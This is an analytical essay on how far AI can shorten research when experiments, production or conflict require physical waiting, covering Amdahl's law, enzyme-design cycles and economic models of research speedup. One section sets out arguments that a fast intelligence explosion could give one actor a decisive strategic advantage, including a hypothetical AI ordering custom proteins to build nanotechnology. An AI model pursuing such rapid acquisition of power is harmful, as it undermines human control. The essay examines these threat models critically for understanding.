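# Waiting on the physical world: how far AI can shorten experiments, production and conflict

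## What is a serial bottleneck, and why does it matter for many AI copies?

A serial bottleneck is the part of a project whose steps have to happen one after another, so extra workers cannot shorten it. The idea comes from computer engineering, where serial steps limit how much a machine gains from more processors. It matters for artificial intelligence because a company that has trained a capable model can run as many copies of it, called instances, as its chips allow. A very large number of instances might finish in weeks what would take people decades if the work is mostly thinking, but they would save much less time if it is mostly waiting for cells to grow or for a machine to come free.

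Suppose a laboratory wants a bacterium to produce more of an enzyme. A biologist designs a change to the bacterium's DNA. The laboratory builds the new DNA, puts it into cells, grows the cells and measures how much enzyme they make. The biologist then uses the result to design the next change. Synthetic biologists, who engineer organisms for practical uses, call this the design-build-test-learn cycle. According to *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*, the field has concentrated on speeding it up.

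Suppose one turn of the cycle takes ten days, with two spent thinking (designing the change and interpreting the measurement) and eight spent waiting. These numbers are invented, but eight days of waiting is plausible. McCarty says in *Levers for Biological Progress* that cloning alone (copying DNA and inserting it into cells) can take up to a week, because each stage takes several hours to a day.

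The ten days are wall-clock time, which is the time that elapses however many people or processors are working. A round is one turn of the cycle, from choosing an experiment to reading its result. Latency is the time from starting one experiment to having its result, here eight days. Throughput is the number of results per unit of time. If the laboratory grows a thousand cultures side by side, each with a different change, its throughput rises a thousandfold but its latency stays at eight days. *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and growing more cultures does not make it divide faster. The biologist cannot use any of the thousand results to choose the next experiment until the eight days are over.

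CondenSeq, a method that tests a whole library of protein sequences at once for their tendency to form clusters in the cell nucleus, also runs in stages that each need the output of the one before. *Characterizing protein sequence determinants of nuclear condensates by high-throughput pooled imaging* gives the timetable: a week to clone the library and make the virus that will carry it into cells, a week to measure the strength of the virus, a week to infect the cells and select those that took it up, and one to two weeks for imaging and analysis. These stages form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, which sets its shortest possible duration, here four to five weeks. Writing the analysis software in an hour instead of two weeks would not bring the result forward, because the software would have been ready in time anyway.

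Serial depth is the smallest number of rounds a task needs when unlimited work can be done in each round. Screening a fixed library of compounds has a depth of one. If the results determine what goes into a second library, screening both has a depth of at least two. Computer scientists have long distinguished the total work in a computation from its depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies this distinction to machine learning and includes simulated physical systems among its examples of inherently serial problems. Finding the depth of a given experimental problem is a question for the theory of adaptive designs, in which earlier results determine later experiments.

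A laboratory can produce many results in only a few rounds of experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory and had it search for cheaper mixtures for making protein outside living cells. In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds, or roughly 5,000 a round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures, also in six rounds. On either count, GPT-5 had six batches of evidence to learn from.

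### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic of serial bottlenecks goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM who doubted the value of linking many processors together. Amdahl (1967) estimated that about 40% of the instructions in working programs were for managing data, and that this housekeeping had to run in sequence. Engineers might halve it, he thought, but were unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit a machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors it had. The paper contains no equations, but later engineers turned its argument into a formula.

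Let a task take one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time that some improvement accelerates, by a factor s. The accelerated part now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. The new duration is the sum of the two, and the speedup is the old duration divided by the new:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

As s grows without limit, p/s goes to zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p).

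In the ten-day loop, p is 0.2. If an AI system thinks 1,000 times faster than the biologist, two days of thinking shrink to about three minutes and the loop takes 8.002 days, a speedup of 1.25. Infinitely fast thinking would give the same figure to two decimal places. Even a modest acceleration gives most of the gain. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on chip design, calculates that speeding up the same 20% share twentyfold yields 1.235. If a laboratory instead left the biologist's speed unchanged and halved the wait, the loop would fall from ten days to six, a speedup of 1.67.

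The overall speedup depends heavily on p, which differs greatly between fields. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) contrasts laboratory science with mathematics, where the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive check can all be handled on a computer, without a physical experiment. This puts p close to one, so even a large s carries over almost fully to the overall speedup. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts after posing about 4,000 open problems to an internal model. By OpenAI's account, an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service.

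The formula also doesn't show which part of the work is serial. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine execution, which AI agents can speed up, and that the other 10% is a chain of insights, which they can't. The maximum speedup is then tenfold, close to the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. In that paper, experiments get faster and ideas are the bottleneck, the reverse of the ten-day loop. The 90% is an assumption, so the match with Amodei's forecast is weak evidence for either.

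The formula also assumes that the stages run one after another. Wang points out that real projects overlap their stages, so elapsed time depends on the critical path, and a faster design tool saves no time if its designs were already waiting for a review slot. Overlap can also shorten a project. A biologist with AI assistance could prepare a next design for each likely result while the cells are still growing. This would save at most the two days of thinking, because the eight days of waiting would remain.

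The formula also assumes that the task stays the same size, and Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone works that way. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Gustafson's group ran three engineering programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8% on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula limits their speedups to roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021. They had given the larger machine a larger problem, with finer grids and more time steps, and compared its time with what a single processor would have needed for that larger problem. This is a real gain in throughput. The laboratory with a thousand cultures gains in the same way. It answers a much bigger question every ten days, but anyone who needs the answer to the original question waits as long as before.

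### What "more AI" can change

If a project takes R rounds, its total duration is

$$T = R \times (t_{\text{think}} + t_{\text{wait}})$$

and "more AI" can act on different parts of this sum. Formal models of AI-assisted research elaborate on it; the bare version is enough to separate more instances, faster instances and better judgment.

More instances can divide up the thinking within a round, to the extent that it divides, and supply many more candidates to test, but they don't shorten the wait for test results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times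 over. Trammell adds that a second copy of the same blueprint adds almost nothing, and that instances of one model tend to share their biases. Extra instances can also produce more candidates than can be tested. In chip design, Wang notes, an agent can produce more variants than the checking tools and engineers can examine, and the number of accepted changes may then fall.

Faster instances shorten the thinking time in every round and run into Amdahl's ceiling. (When the experiment is itself a computation, faster chips shorten the wait as well.)

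Better judgment reduces R, because a system that picks more informative experiments, or learns more from each result, needs fewer rounds. Suppose the enzyme project takes twelve rounds, or 120 days. Thinking 1,000 times faster would cut the total to 96 days. Halving the number of rounds, with thinking at human speed, would cut it to 60, and doing both would cut it to 48. A system with better judgment may also find a quicker experiment that answers the same question. But it cannot make a given experiment finish early or reduce R below the serial depth of the problem.

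### Where the waiting comes from

The eight days of waiting stand for delays of very different kinds, and they would yield to different remedies.

Some of the delay is physical. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Experimenters don't set these rates, but they often choose which process to wait for. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes.

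When equipment is scarce, experiments also have to wait for it. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a hypothetical search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, simulations cut them to forty, the programme picks six to synthesise, and only two fit the instrument schedule. A second instrument would shorten the wait, but each measurement would still take as long.

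Rules and institutions cause delays that no instrument can shorten. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists visas, peer review, approvals for access to protected genomic data, and legal agreements between universities. The last two can each take many months. People could decide to change all of these, but some delays are useful. DeBardeleben notes that facility queues and release reviews protect safety and public trust.

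The remaining source of delay is other agents' reactions. A company that changes its prices has to wait to see how its competitors respond, and an army that tries a new tactic has to wait for the enemy to adapt before it knows how well the tactic works. Unlike with a queue or a permit, the other side may benefit from prolonging the delay or hiding its response.

Nature fixes only the first of the four sources. In the GPT-5 laboratory, reactions were meant to incubate for 20 hours. Six rounds therefore account for about five days of incubation if all the plates in a round run together, but the whole project took six months. Some of the difference went on preparing and running hundreds of plates, and between rounds the staff bought reagents that GPT-5 had asked for and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Smith and colleagues also mention that incubation times could drift from the plan when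 the laboratory was busy. A slow project is therefore poor evidence of a slow natural process, and an estimate of how much time AI could save should consider both the five days and the six months.

### Why the question arises in arguments about AI risk

Some of the gravest predictions about AI depend on how fast thinking turns into physical power. The feared outcome is that one actor gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition, "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, reconstructs the argument that a system able to improve its own intelligence would do so at an accelerating rate, an "intelligence explosion", and would probably gain the decisive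 advantage as a result.

This argument depends heavily on speed. Shulman (2011) reasoned that a state with a few months' lead in advanced AI might leave its rivals many technological generations behind, and that a gap of that size, far more than any single new weapon, could let it safely disarm a nuclear power. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), wrote that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to such an advantage. Without them, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

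Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, had attacked the premise years earlier in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his personal blog, The Technium. The essay criticizes a scenario in which a newly created AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders custom proteins by email, receives them by courier two days later and has working nanotechnology. Kelly calls this mistake "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He argues that nobody can learn how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulation does not fully remove the delay, since researchers have to check a simulated cell against real cells that live at their own pace. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues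 that, even for superintelligent systems, parallel experiments raise throughput but knowledge still accumulates in sequence.

Kelly is right that thinking cannot replace a measurement nobody has made, and this is enough to rule out the two-day scenario. But Shulman's argument only requires a timescale of months, and Kelly doesn't estimate how many rounds of measurement a given technology needs. The essay's examples (ageing, nuclear fusion, particle colliders) are among the slowest available, and Kelly also grants that a superhuman AI would probably speed up discovery significantly.

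The enzyme project shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose one generation of some technology takes twelve ten-day rounds, and one state leads another by 180 days. At human speed, the lead equals one and a half generations. With thinking 1,000 times faster, it equals just under two. If better judgment also cuts the twelve rounds to two, a generation takes 16 days and the same lead equals about eleven generations. These figures leave out the time needed to manufacture anything in quantity, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives as a separate reason for doubt. It argues that because robotics is advancing comparatively slowly, AI may not, at least in the short term, allow a state to build the relevant weapons fast enough.

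## How much does faster thinking help when experiments take a fixed time?

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An extra pilot has a high marginal return in an air force with idle planes, but almost none if there are no planes left to fly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed treating intelligence as an input and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

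### Amodei's five limits

In his essay, Amodei imagines an AI system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five factors that could hold it back. Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond. Data can be scarce, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few accelerator results to choose between many theories. Some systems are so chaotic that a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out some shortcuts. Physical laws limit, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

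For experiments, the speed of the outside world matters most because scientists often have to run many in sequence, each building on the last. A major project such as developing a cure for cancer may have an "irreducible minimum" duration, however intelligent the system working on it.

Amodei still expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A lack of skill seems to limit these discoveries more than lengthy experiments do, because the same few people often make several of them and because many came later than they could have. CRISPR, for example, adapts a component of the bacterial immune system that biologists first noticed in the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realised it could be repurposed to edit genes.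 Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, also don't depend on one another, so separate groups of AI instances could pursue them at the same time.

The CRISPR example is less clear-cut than it looks, because biologists in the 1980s did not know what the component did, and finding out took experiments as well as ideas. Ideas that could have come sooner are also easier to notice in hindsight than experiments that nobody could have sped up. The essay does not count how many discoveries had to wait for earlier ones.

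Amodei argues that over longer periods, intelligence increasingly "routes around" the other factors. An AI system might devise a cell-culture test that replaces an experiment on live animals, or choose a first round of experiments so well that the second can go straight to the key questions. An AI that improves itself would keep getting smarter, but the pace of science outside AI would depend more and more on factors other than intelligence.

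In the essay, Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. This suggests that the limit he has in mind is a minimum delay rather than a simple cap on speed, because the average pace would be at least as high in the first case as in the second. If a chain of experiments takes two years, nobody can complete it in one, but ten years leave room for five such chains in succession and any number of others in parallel.

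### A three-year biology project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, turned the idea of a minimum delay into a formula:

$$\text{total research time} = \frac{\text{compressible time}}{\text{acceleration factor}} + \text{non-compressible time}$$

The acceleration factor is how many times faster AI makes the compressible work. Non-compressible time covers waits, such as for cells to grow or a tumour to develop, that stay the same length in the formula whatever the technology.

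Hebenstreit and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory, 3 of which are spent waiting on biological processes. They consider a modest acceleration, with both kinds of work done 2 times faster, and a very large one, with cognitive work done 100 times faster and physical work 25 times faster. The table gives the resulting duration in months.

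| | Laboratory work unaccelerated | Laboratory work 2× faster | Laboratory work 25× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work unaccelerated | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2× faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100× faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

With the largest factors, the cognitive work shrinks to about a week and the compressible laboratory work to about eleven days. The three months of waiting then make up 83% of the project, up from 8%. Faster thinking alone cuts the total to about a third, and adding fast robots cuts it to a tenth. Even infinite factors would save only another 0.6 months.

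The result depends much more on the assumed three months of waiting than on the exact speedup factors. Cutting the factors from 100 to 10 and from 25 to 5 would lengthen the project to 7.2 months, still five times faster than today. But even with the original factors, the project would take about 6.5 months if 6 of the 12 laboratory months were spent waiting, and just over a year if all 12 were. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect fields that rely on whole animals to gain less than those that work with computers or isolated cells.

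Hebenstreit and colleagues took the acceleration factors from a review of the literature up to March 2025. The review found 16 publications that reported a measured or estimated speedup for a research task, and these yielded 20 factors. The factors formed two clusters. The lower cluster was below 3, and the upper cluster was above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. They used a factor of 2, from the lower cluster, to represent the AI of the time, and the upper cluster to represent highly advanced future systems.

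A factor of 100 looks reasonable for some cognitive tasks. PaperQA2, a system that searches and summarises scientific papers, wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Blekhman describes two more recent systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which finished in hours the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis that would take a team weeks or months. But the formula applies the same factor to everything it classes as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and a paper first posted as a preprint takes another 199 days to appear in a journal. In one study peer review lasted 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Most of that time is waiting for people, so faster thinking would not shorten it unless institutions changed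 their procedures. If eight of the 24 cognitive months were waits that stayed the same length, the project would take 11.5 months instead of 3.6. A company or government that uses its results without publishing them would avoid much of this delay.

The factor of 25 for laboratory work has a different weakness, because several of the reported speedups are gains in throughput. One robotic chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, handling 16 samples at a time around the clock. At half a day each, the same experiments would have taken 344 days by hand, about 40 times as long. The reactions themselves may have been no faster. If each experiment had depended on the result of the one before, handling 16 at a time would have saved no time. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn against confusing speed with throughput, yet their formula divides months of laboratory work by a factor drawn partly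 from throughput. That calculation is valid only where the work consists of many independent samples.

They also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, each of whom had led a study published in a high-impact journal. The respondents' projects had lasted 72 months on average, twice as long as the example, with a similar share of cognitive work (73%, against 67%). Most respondents thought factors of about 100 and 25 were too high for the core scientific work in their own projects. All seven who answered on experiment design called the factor an overestimate, as did seven of eight on carrying out experiments and seven of eight on generating hypotheses. Respondents were more receptive on paperwork, where four of seven found the factor plausible for ethics approval and four of eight for preparing manuscripts.

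Eight people are too few to settle the question, and it is hard to judge a hypothetical system that manages robots with little supervision. Their comments on waiting may be more informative than their ratings, because they concern real projects. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time. Another had measured an effect three months after an intervention, and that wait alone would use up the whole non-compressible allowance in the worked example.

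Hebenstreit and colleagues wanted estimates that applied to research as people do it now, so they left out two ways of reducing the allowance: replacing laboratory experiments with simulations, and using AI to pick experiments so that fewer are needed. Their tenfold figure is therefore an estimate for a project that keeps the same experiments in the same order, not an upper limit on what AI could do for biology.

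### Moving money to the bottleneck

A laboratory that spends less on thinking can spend more on something else. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) is an economist's answer to Amodei's question about marginal returns. Jones accounts for this shift in spending by asking how much progress a fixed research budget buys.

In the model, research consists of many tasks, each done either by people or by machines. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Write r(j) for the output at task j. The rate of progress is then proportional to a kind of average over all the tasks:

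$$R = \left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

The parameter θ (theta) determines which kind of average this is, and so how strongly a weak task holds back the rest. At θ = 1 it is the arithmetic mean, so a high output on one task makes up for a low output on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst task counts. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the arithmetic mean grows without limit, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Jones assumes that θ is negative.

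Now suppose that θ = −1, that machines take a third of research spending, and that they become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. The rate of progress rises by a factor of only 2.25. Jones derives this from a general formula, in which s is the machines' initial share of spending:

$$\text{maximum speedup} = (1-s)^{-(\theta-1)/\theta}$$

With s = 1/3 and θ = −1 the exponent is −2, and (2/3)⁻² = 2.25.

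The exponent of −2 combines two separate gains, which are easier to see if we treat r(j) as the speed at which a task gets done. Each task then takes time proportional to 1/r(j), and the harmonic mean amounts to adding up these times. The first-order condition in the appendix to Jones's paper implies that a laboratory that has divided its budget in the best way spends money on each task in proportion to r(j) raised to the power θ. At θ = −1, spending is proportional to the task's time, so machines that take a third of the money also take a third of the time. If they become infinitely fast and the laboratory doesn't change how it spends the rest of its budget, the total time falls by a third and research goes 1.5 times faster. Amdahl's law gives the same figure when an improvement removes a third of a task.

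The other gain comes from spending the machines' third of the budget on the human tasks, which the laboratory can do because infinitely productive machines cost next to nothing to use. Spending on people rises from two thirds of the budget to all of it, again a factor of 1.5. In the model, 1.5 times as many researchers finish each remaining task 1.5 times as fast, so the two gains multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

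Unlike money, elapsed time can't be moved in this way. If the remaining task is an eight-day wait for bacteria to grow, hiring 50% more technicians will not shorten it. The laboratory could instead use the savings to start more projects. If a team costs the same whether it is busy or waiting, the savings pay for 50% more teams. With all the teams working 1.5 times as fast, the laboratory finishes 2.25 times as many projects a year. Each project is still only 1.5 times as fast, and the extra ones are worth having only if they answer different questions.

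Much of the third of spending counted as machines goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI would not replace. Jones calculates that if AI performs only half of the machine tasks, infinite productivity at those tasks raises progress by a factor of 1.44, or 1.2 if the money spent on them is not moved to other tasks.

The ceilings rise steeply if AI also takes over tasks that people now do. For infinitely productive AI, Jones gives a ceiling of 4 if it automates 25% of human research tasks and 225 if it automates 90%. The table compares these ceilings with the speedup when spending is not reallocated, again assuming θ = −1 and that a third of spending initially goes to machines.

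| Human tasks automated | Maximum speedup if money moves to the remaining tasks | Maximum speedup if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

To reach 225, the laboratory would have to put its entire budget into the last tenth of the human tasks, employ fifteen times as many people on them, and get fifteen times the output. That may be possible if the task is inspecting thousands of samples, but it isn't if the task is following one group of patients for a year. Jones calls AI "transformative" for a field if it raises the rate of progress tenfold, and finds that this requires automating about half of human tasks when θ = −1. Making an individual project ten times faster, with no gain from moving money, would require automating 85% of tasks.

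These multiples describe the initial jump in progress. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, the gain shrinks over time. Jones expects this for outcomes that normally grow exponentially, such as income per person.

As evidence for θ = −1, Jones cites an earlier study, written with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, that estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were negative in every field and typically about −1. But the study compared teams made up of different people, and a parameter that describes how colleagues depend on one another may not describe how AI and experiments do. Experience with earlier machines provides a rougher check. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones added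 the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known. Such a proposal is usually the beginning of a research project, since somebody still has to find out whether the material is useful.

These examples make a θ near 1 hard to believe. They are less helpful for telling whether the true value is −0.5 or −2, and the maximum speedup depends heavily on that. With a third of spending on machines and no further automation, it would be about 3.4 at θ = −0.5 and 1.8 at θ = −2.

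### How many researchers can work at once

In Jones's model, 1.5 times as many researchers get 1.5 times as much done. Trammell examines what happens when output stops rising in proportion to the number of researchers. Trammell's example is a robot factory that could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hired. The question becomes urgent if AI can do AI research, because better AI could then multiply the number of researchers very quickly.

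Standard models of this process weigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas as a field advances against the growing number of researchers looking for them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, once AI does the research, the growth in researchers could outweigh the growing difficulty, and progress would accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of this balance for three areas of AI research. A value above 1 means that progress speeds up after full automation, and the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. If these estimates held and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

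Trammell objects that these models let any number of researchers contribute at once. The alternative is to cap their contribution:

$$\text{effective research} = \min(\text{research effort available},\ \text{research effort usable at once})$$

The cap rises with better "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets people or AI systems divide up research, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. For the robot factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would be another, because engineers could test many changes at once. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers, but current methods can use only 10,000 of them on a problem. The company would double its effective effort if better methods let it use 20,000, but would gain nothing by adding another million researchers.

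The cap comes partly from experiments that must run one after another and partly from the need for coordination. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes faster chips or some other technical advance. A company could not avoid running experiments in sequence by trying everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many even to store. Coordination matters because a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and spread out across promising directions.

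AI may ease the coordination problem a lot. New instances can start with everything their predecessors knew and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. That jump would not help with serial depth. The model combines both problems in a single cap, so anyone applying it to laboratory science would have to work out which one is responsible for the cap.

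Trammell distinguishes three cases, according to how fast the cap rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the available research effort, it never becomes a constraint and the standard prediction stands.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology under development, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

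Trammell still thinks an explosion in technology is likely once AI automates research, and believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held back research more than the difficulty of using them in parallel. So history provides little evidence about the limit on parallel research, which was rarely reached. AI could also get around this limit if each instance thought better, without adding more instances. Instances of one model now share their biases, but Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

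*The Novelty Bottleneck* takes a more extreme position, in which insights form a chain that faster instances can speed up but extra instances can't. A system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could go through a year's worth of insights in a few days if none of them had to wait for an experiment. The idea of a single chain conflicts with Amodei's view that many major discoveries are independent of each other. Both positions are assumptions about how ideas depend on one another, and testing Trammell's model would help decide between them.

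Trammell proposes such a test, in which researchers would give larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. They would measure each population's progress over a fixed period and find the point at which additional agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. They could then invest in better coordination tools and see how far that point moves. The fixed period is important because returns also fall over a long project as the easy improvements run out, and the experiment has to separate this from the effect of crowding. Trammell's underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a complementary study of past improvements to NanoGPT. Improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, while those that work only in combination with earlier ones probably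 had to be found in sequence.

NanoGPT is small and quick to train, so the agents would spend little time waiting. We would learn a lot from the experiment about coordination, but much less about problems where each test takes weeks. Chan and colleagues treat slow processes as a separate obstacle from the difficulty of dividing up research. Their main example is long training runs. They say direct evidence is lacking on how much such processes could hold back AI progress.

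### What gets past the waiting

The enzyme project, with twelve rounds of two days' thinking and eight days' waiting, shows how the models differ. In all of them, faster thinking alone can't reduce the project below its 96 days of waiting, but they differ on what else might.

In the formula of Hebenstreit and colleagues, only faster laboratory work can still help, and only if part of the eight days is handling rather than growth, since nothing can substitute for the growth itself. In Jones's model, money can be a partial substitute. If thinking takes a fifth of the budget as well as a fifth of the time, infinitely productive AI raises progress per dollar by a factor of up to 1.56. One factor of 1.25 comes from saving time, and another 1.25 comes from spending the savings on the remaining work. If that work is waiting, the extra spending pays for more projects but doesn't produce an earlier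 result.

Under Trammell's cap, extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of ways to use them at any given moment, which in Jones's notation would be a θ of minus infinity. Over time, however, researchers can raise the cap, for example by building the simulator. Amodei similarly distinguishes the short run, in which the outside world limits progress, from the long run, in which intelligence makes it possible to work around those limits. Much of the apparent disagreement between a speedup of 1.5 and one of 225 therefore comes from different assumptions about how much of the research process AI has had time to change.

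Which figure is relevant also depends on the question. If a health ministry wants as many new treatments as possible for its money, it should care about total output, so the higher figures in Jones's table are relevant. If a government wants a particular technology before its rival gets it, it has to look at how long a single project takes. Extra projects help it only if they are alternative routes to the same goal, and then only by raising the chance that one works early.

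Most of the numbers that would narrow these ranges are missing. The eight researchers in the Vienna survey estimated how long each kind of task had taken, but not how much of the laboratory time was unavoidable waiting. Laboratories could find this out by recording when each sample is being handled and when it is growing. Jones proposes measuring θ with AI benchmarks, by improving or worsening the performance of single tasks and observing the effect on the final result. Nobody has yet estimated how θ behaves when the change is in AI rather than in colleagues. Trammell writes that the speed at which the cap on parallel research rises has "barely been studied". For AI research, a few companies hold much of the evidence, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report how much training runs and experiments delay their progress.

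None of the three formal models includes the number of rounds as a separate variable. Yet in the enzyme project, halving the rounds saved much more time than faster thinking did. A laboratory could measure how many rounds AI saves by giving an AI system and a human team the same problem and equipment, and counting the rounds each needs to reach the same result.

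## Which experiments can run in parallel, and which must wait for earlier results?

A laboratory with enough space and money can run any number of experiments at once, but this saves less time the more the early results change what is worth testing next. Computer scientists and statisticians have worked out how many rounds of experiments a search needs for several kinds of problem. The simplest are searching a list of unrelated candidates, finding a threshold on a scale, and following a chain in which each result determines the next experiment.

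### Candidates, thresholds and chains

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of 10,000 compounds kill a certain bacterium, and the result for one compound doesn't help predict the others. The laboratory can test them in any order and in batches of any size. Testing 100 at a time takes 100 rounds, and testing 1,000 at a time takes ten. Doubling the equipment halves the length of the project, until all the compounds fit into one round.

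A laboratory that needs only one working compound can save tests by stopping when it finds one, but testing in large batches loses part of that saving. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) calculated in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* that if exactly one of n candidates is right, the best strategy with k rounds needs about n(k + 1)/(2k) tests on average. That is n tests in one round, 0.75n in two rounds and about 0.5n with one candidate per round. Running everything at once therefore takes at most about twice as many tests as testing one at a time.

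Sometimes one test can cover many candidates. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. The laboratory numbers the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and mixes ten pools. The first pool contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. Testing all ten pools in one round gives the infected sample's number. With two infected samples, the results would mix the digits of both numbers. Brânzei and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the number of tests in a one-round design must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of infected samples.

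Finding a threshold is different, because each result says something about all the other values. Suppose a laboratory is looking for the lowest of a million ordered doses that kills the bacterium, and knows that the highest one does. Testing the middle dose halves the range. Testing m evenly spaced doses at once divides it into m + 1 parts, and only one part can contain the threshold. For N doses the number of rounds is therefore

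$$\text{rounds} = \left\lceil \frac{\log N}{\log (m+1)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, showed that no other strategy needs fewer rounds in the worst case.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Duration with ten-day rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 200 days |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 60 days |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 30 days |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 20 days |
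| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 10 days |

A laboratory that runs 999 tests per round instead of one finishes in a tenth of the time. Snir concluded that searching "does not admit an efficient parallel solution". That is fair for someone paying for processors, but less so for someone in a hurry, because the first few extra tests save a lot of time. Running nine tests per round instead of one saves 140 days, while running 99 saves only another 30.

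When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, running them in parallel saves time only if the laboratory starts some before it knows whether they will be needed. Suppose a project has six stages, and each stage's experiment has ten possible outcomes, each leading to a different next experiment. Done in order, the project takes six experiments in six rounds. To finish in one round, the laboratory would have to run every experiment that might be needed: one for the first stage, ten for the second, 100 for the third and so on up to 100,000 for the sixth. It would run 111,111 experiments in total and use the results of only six.

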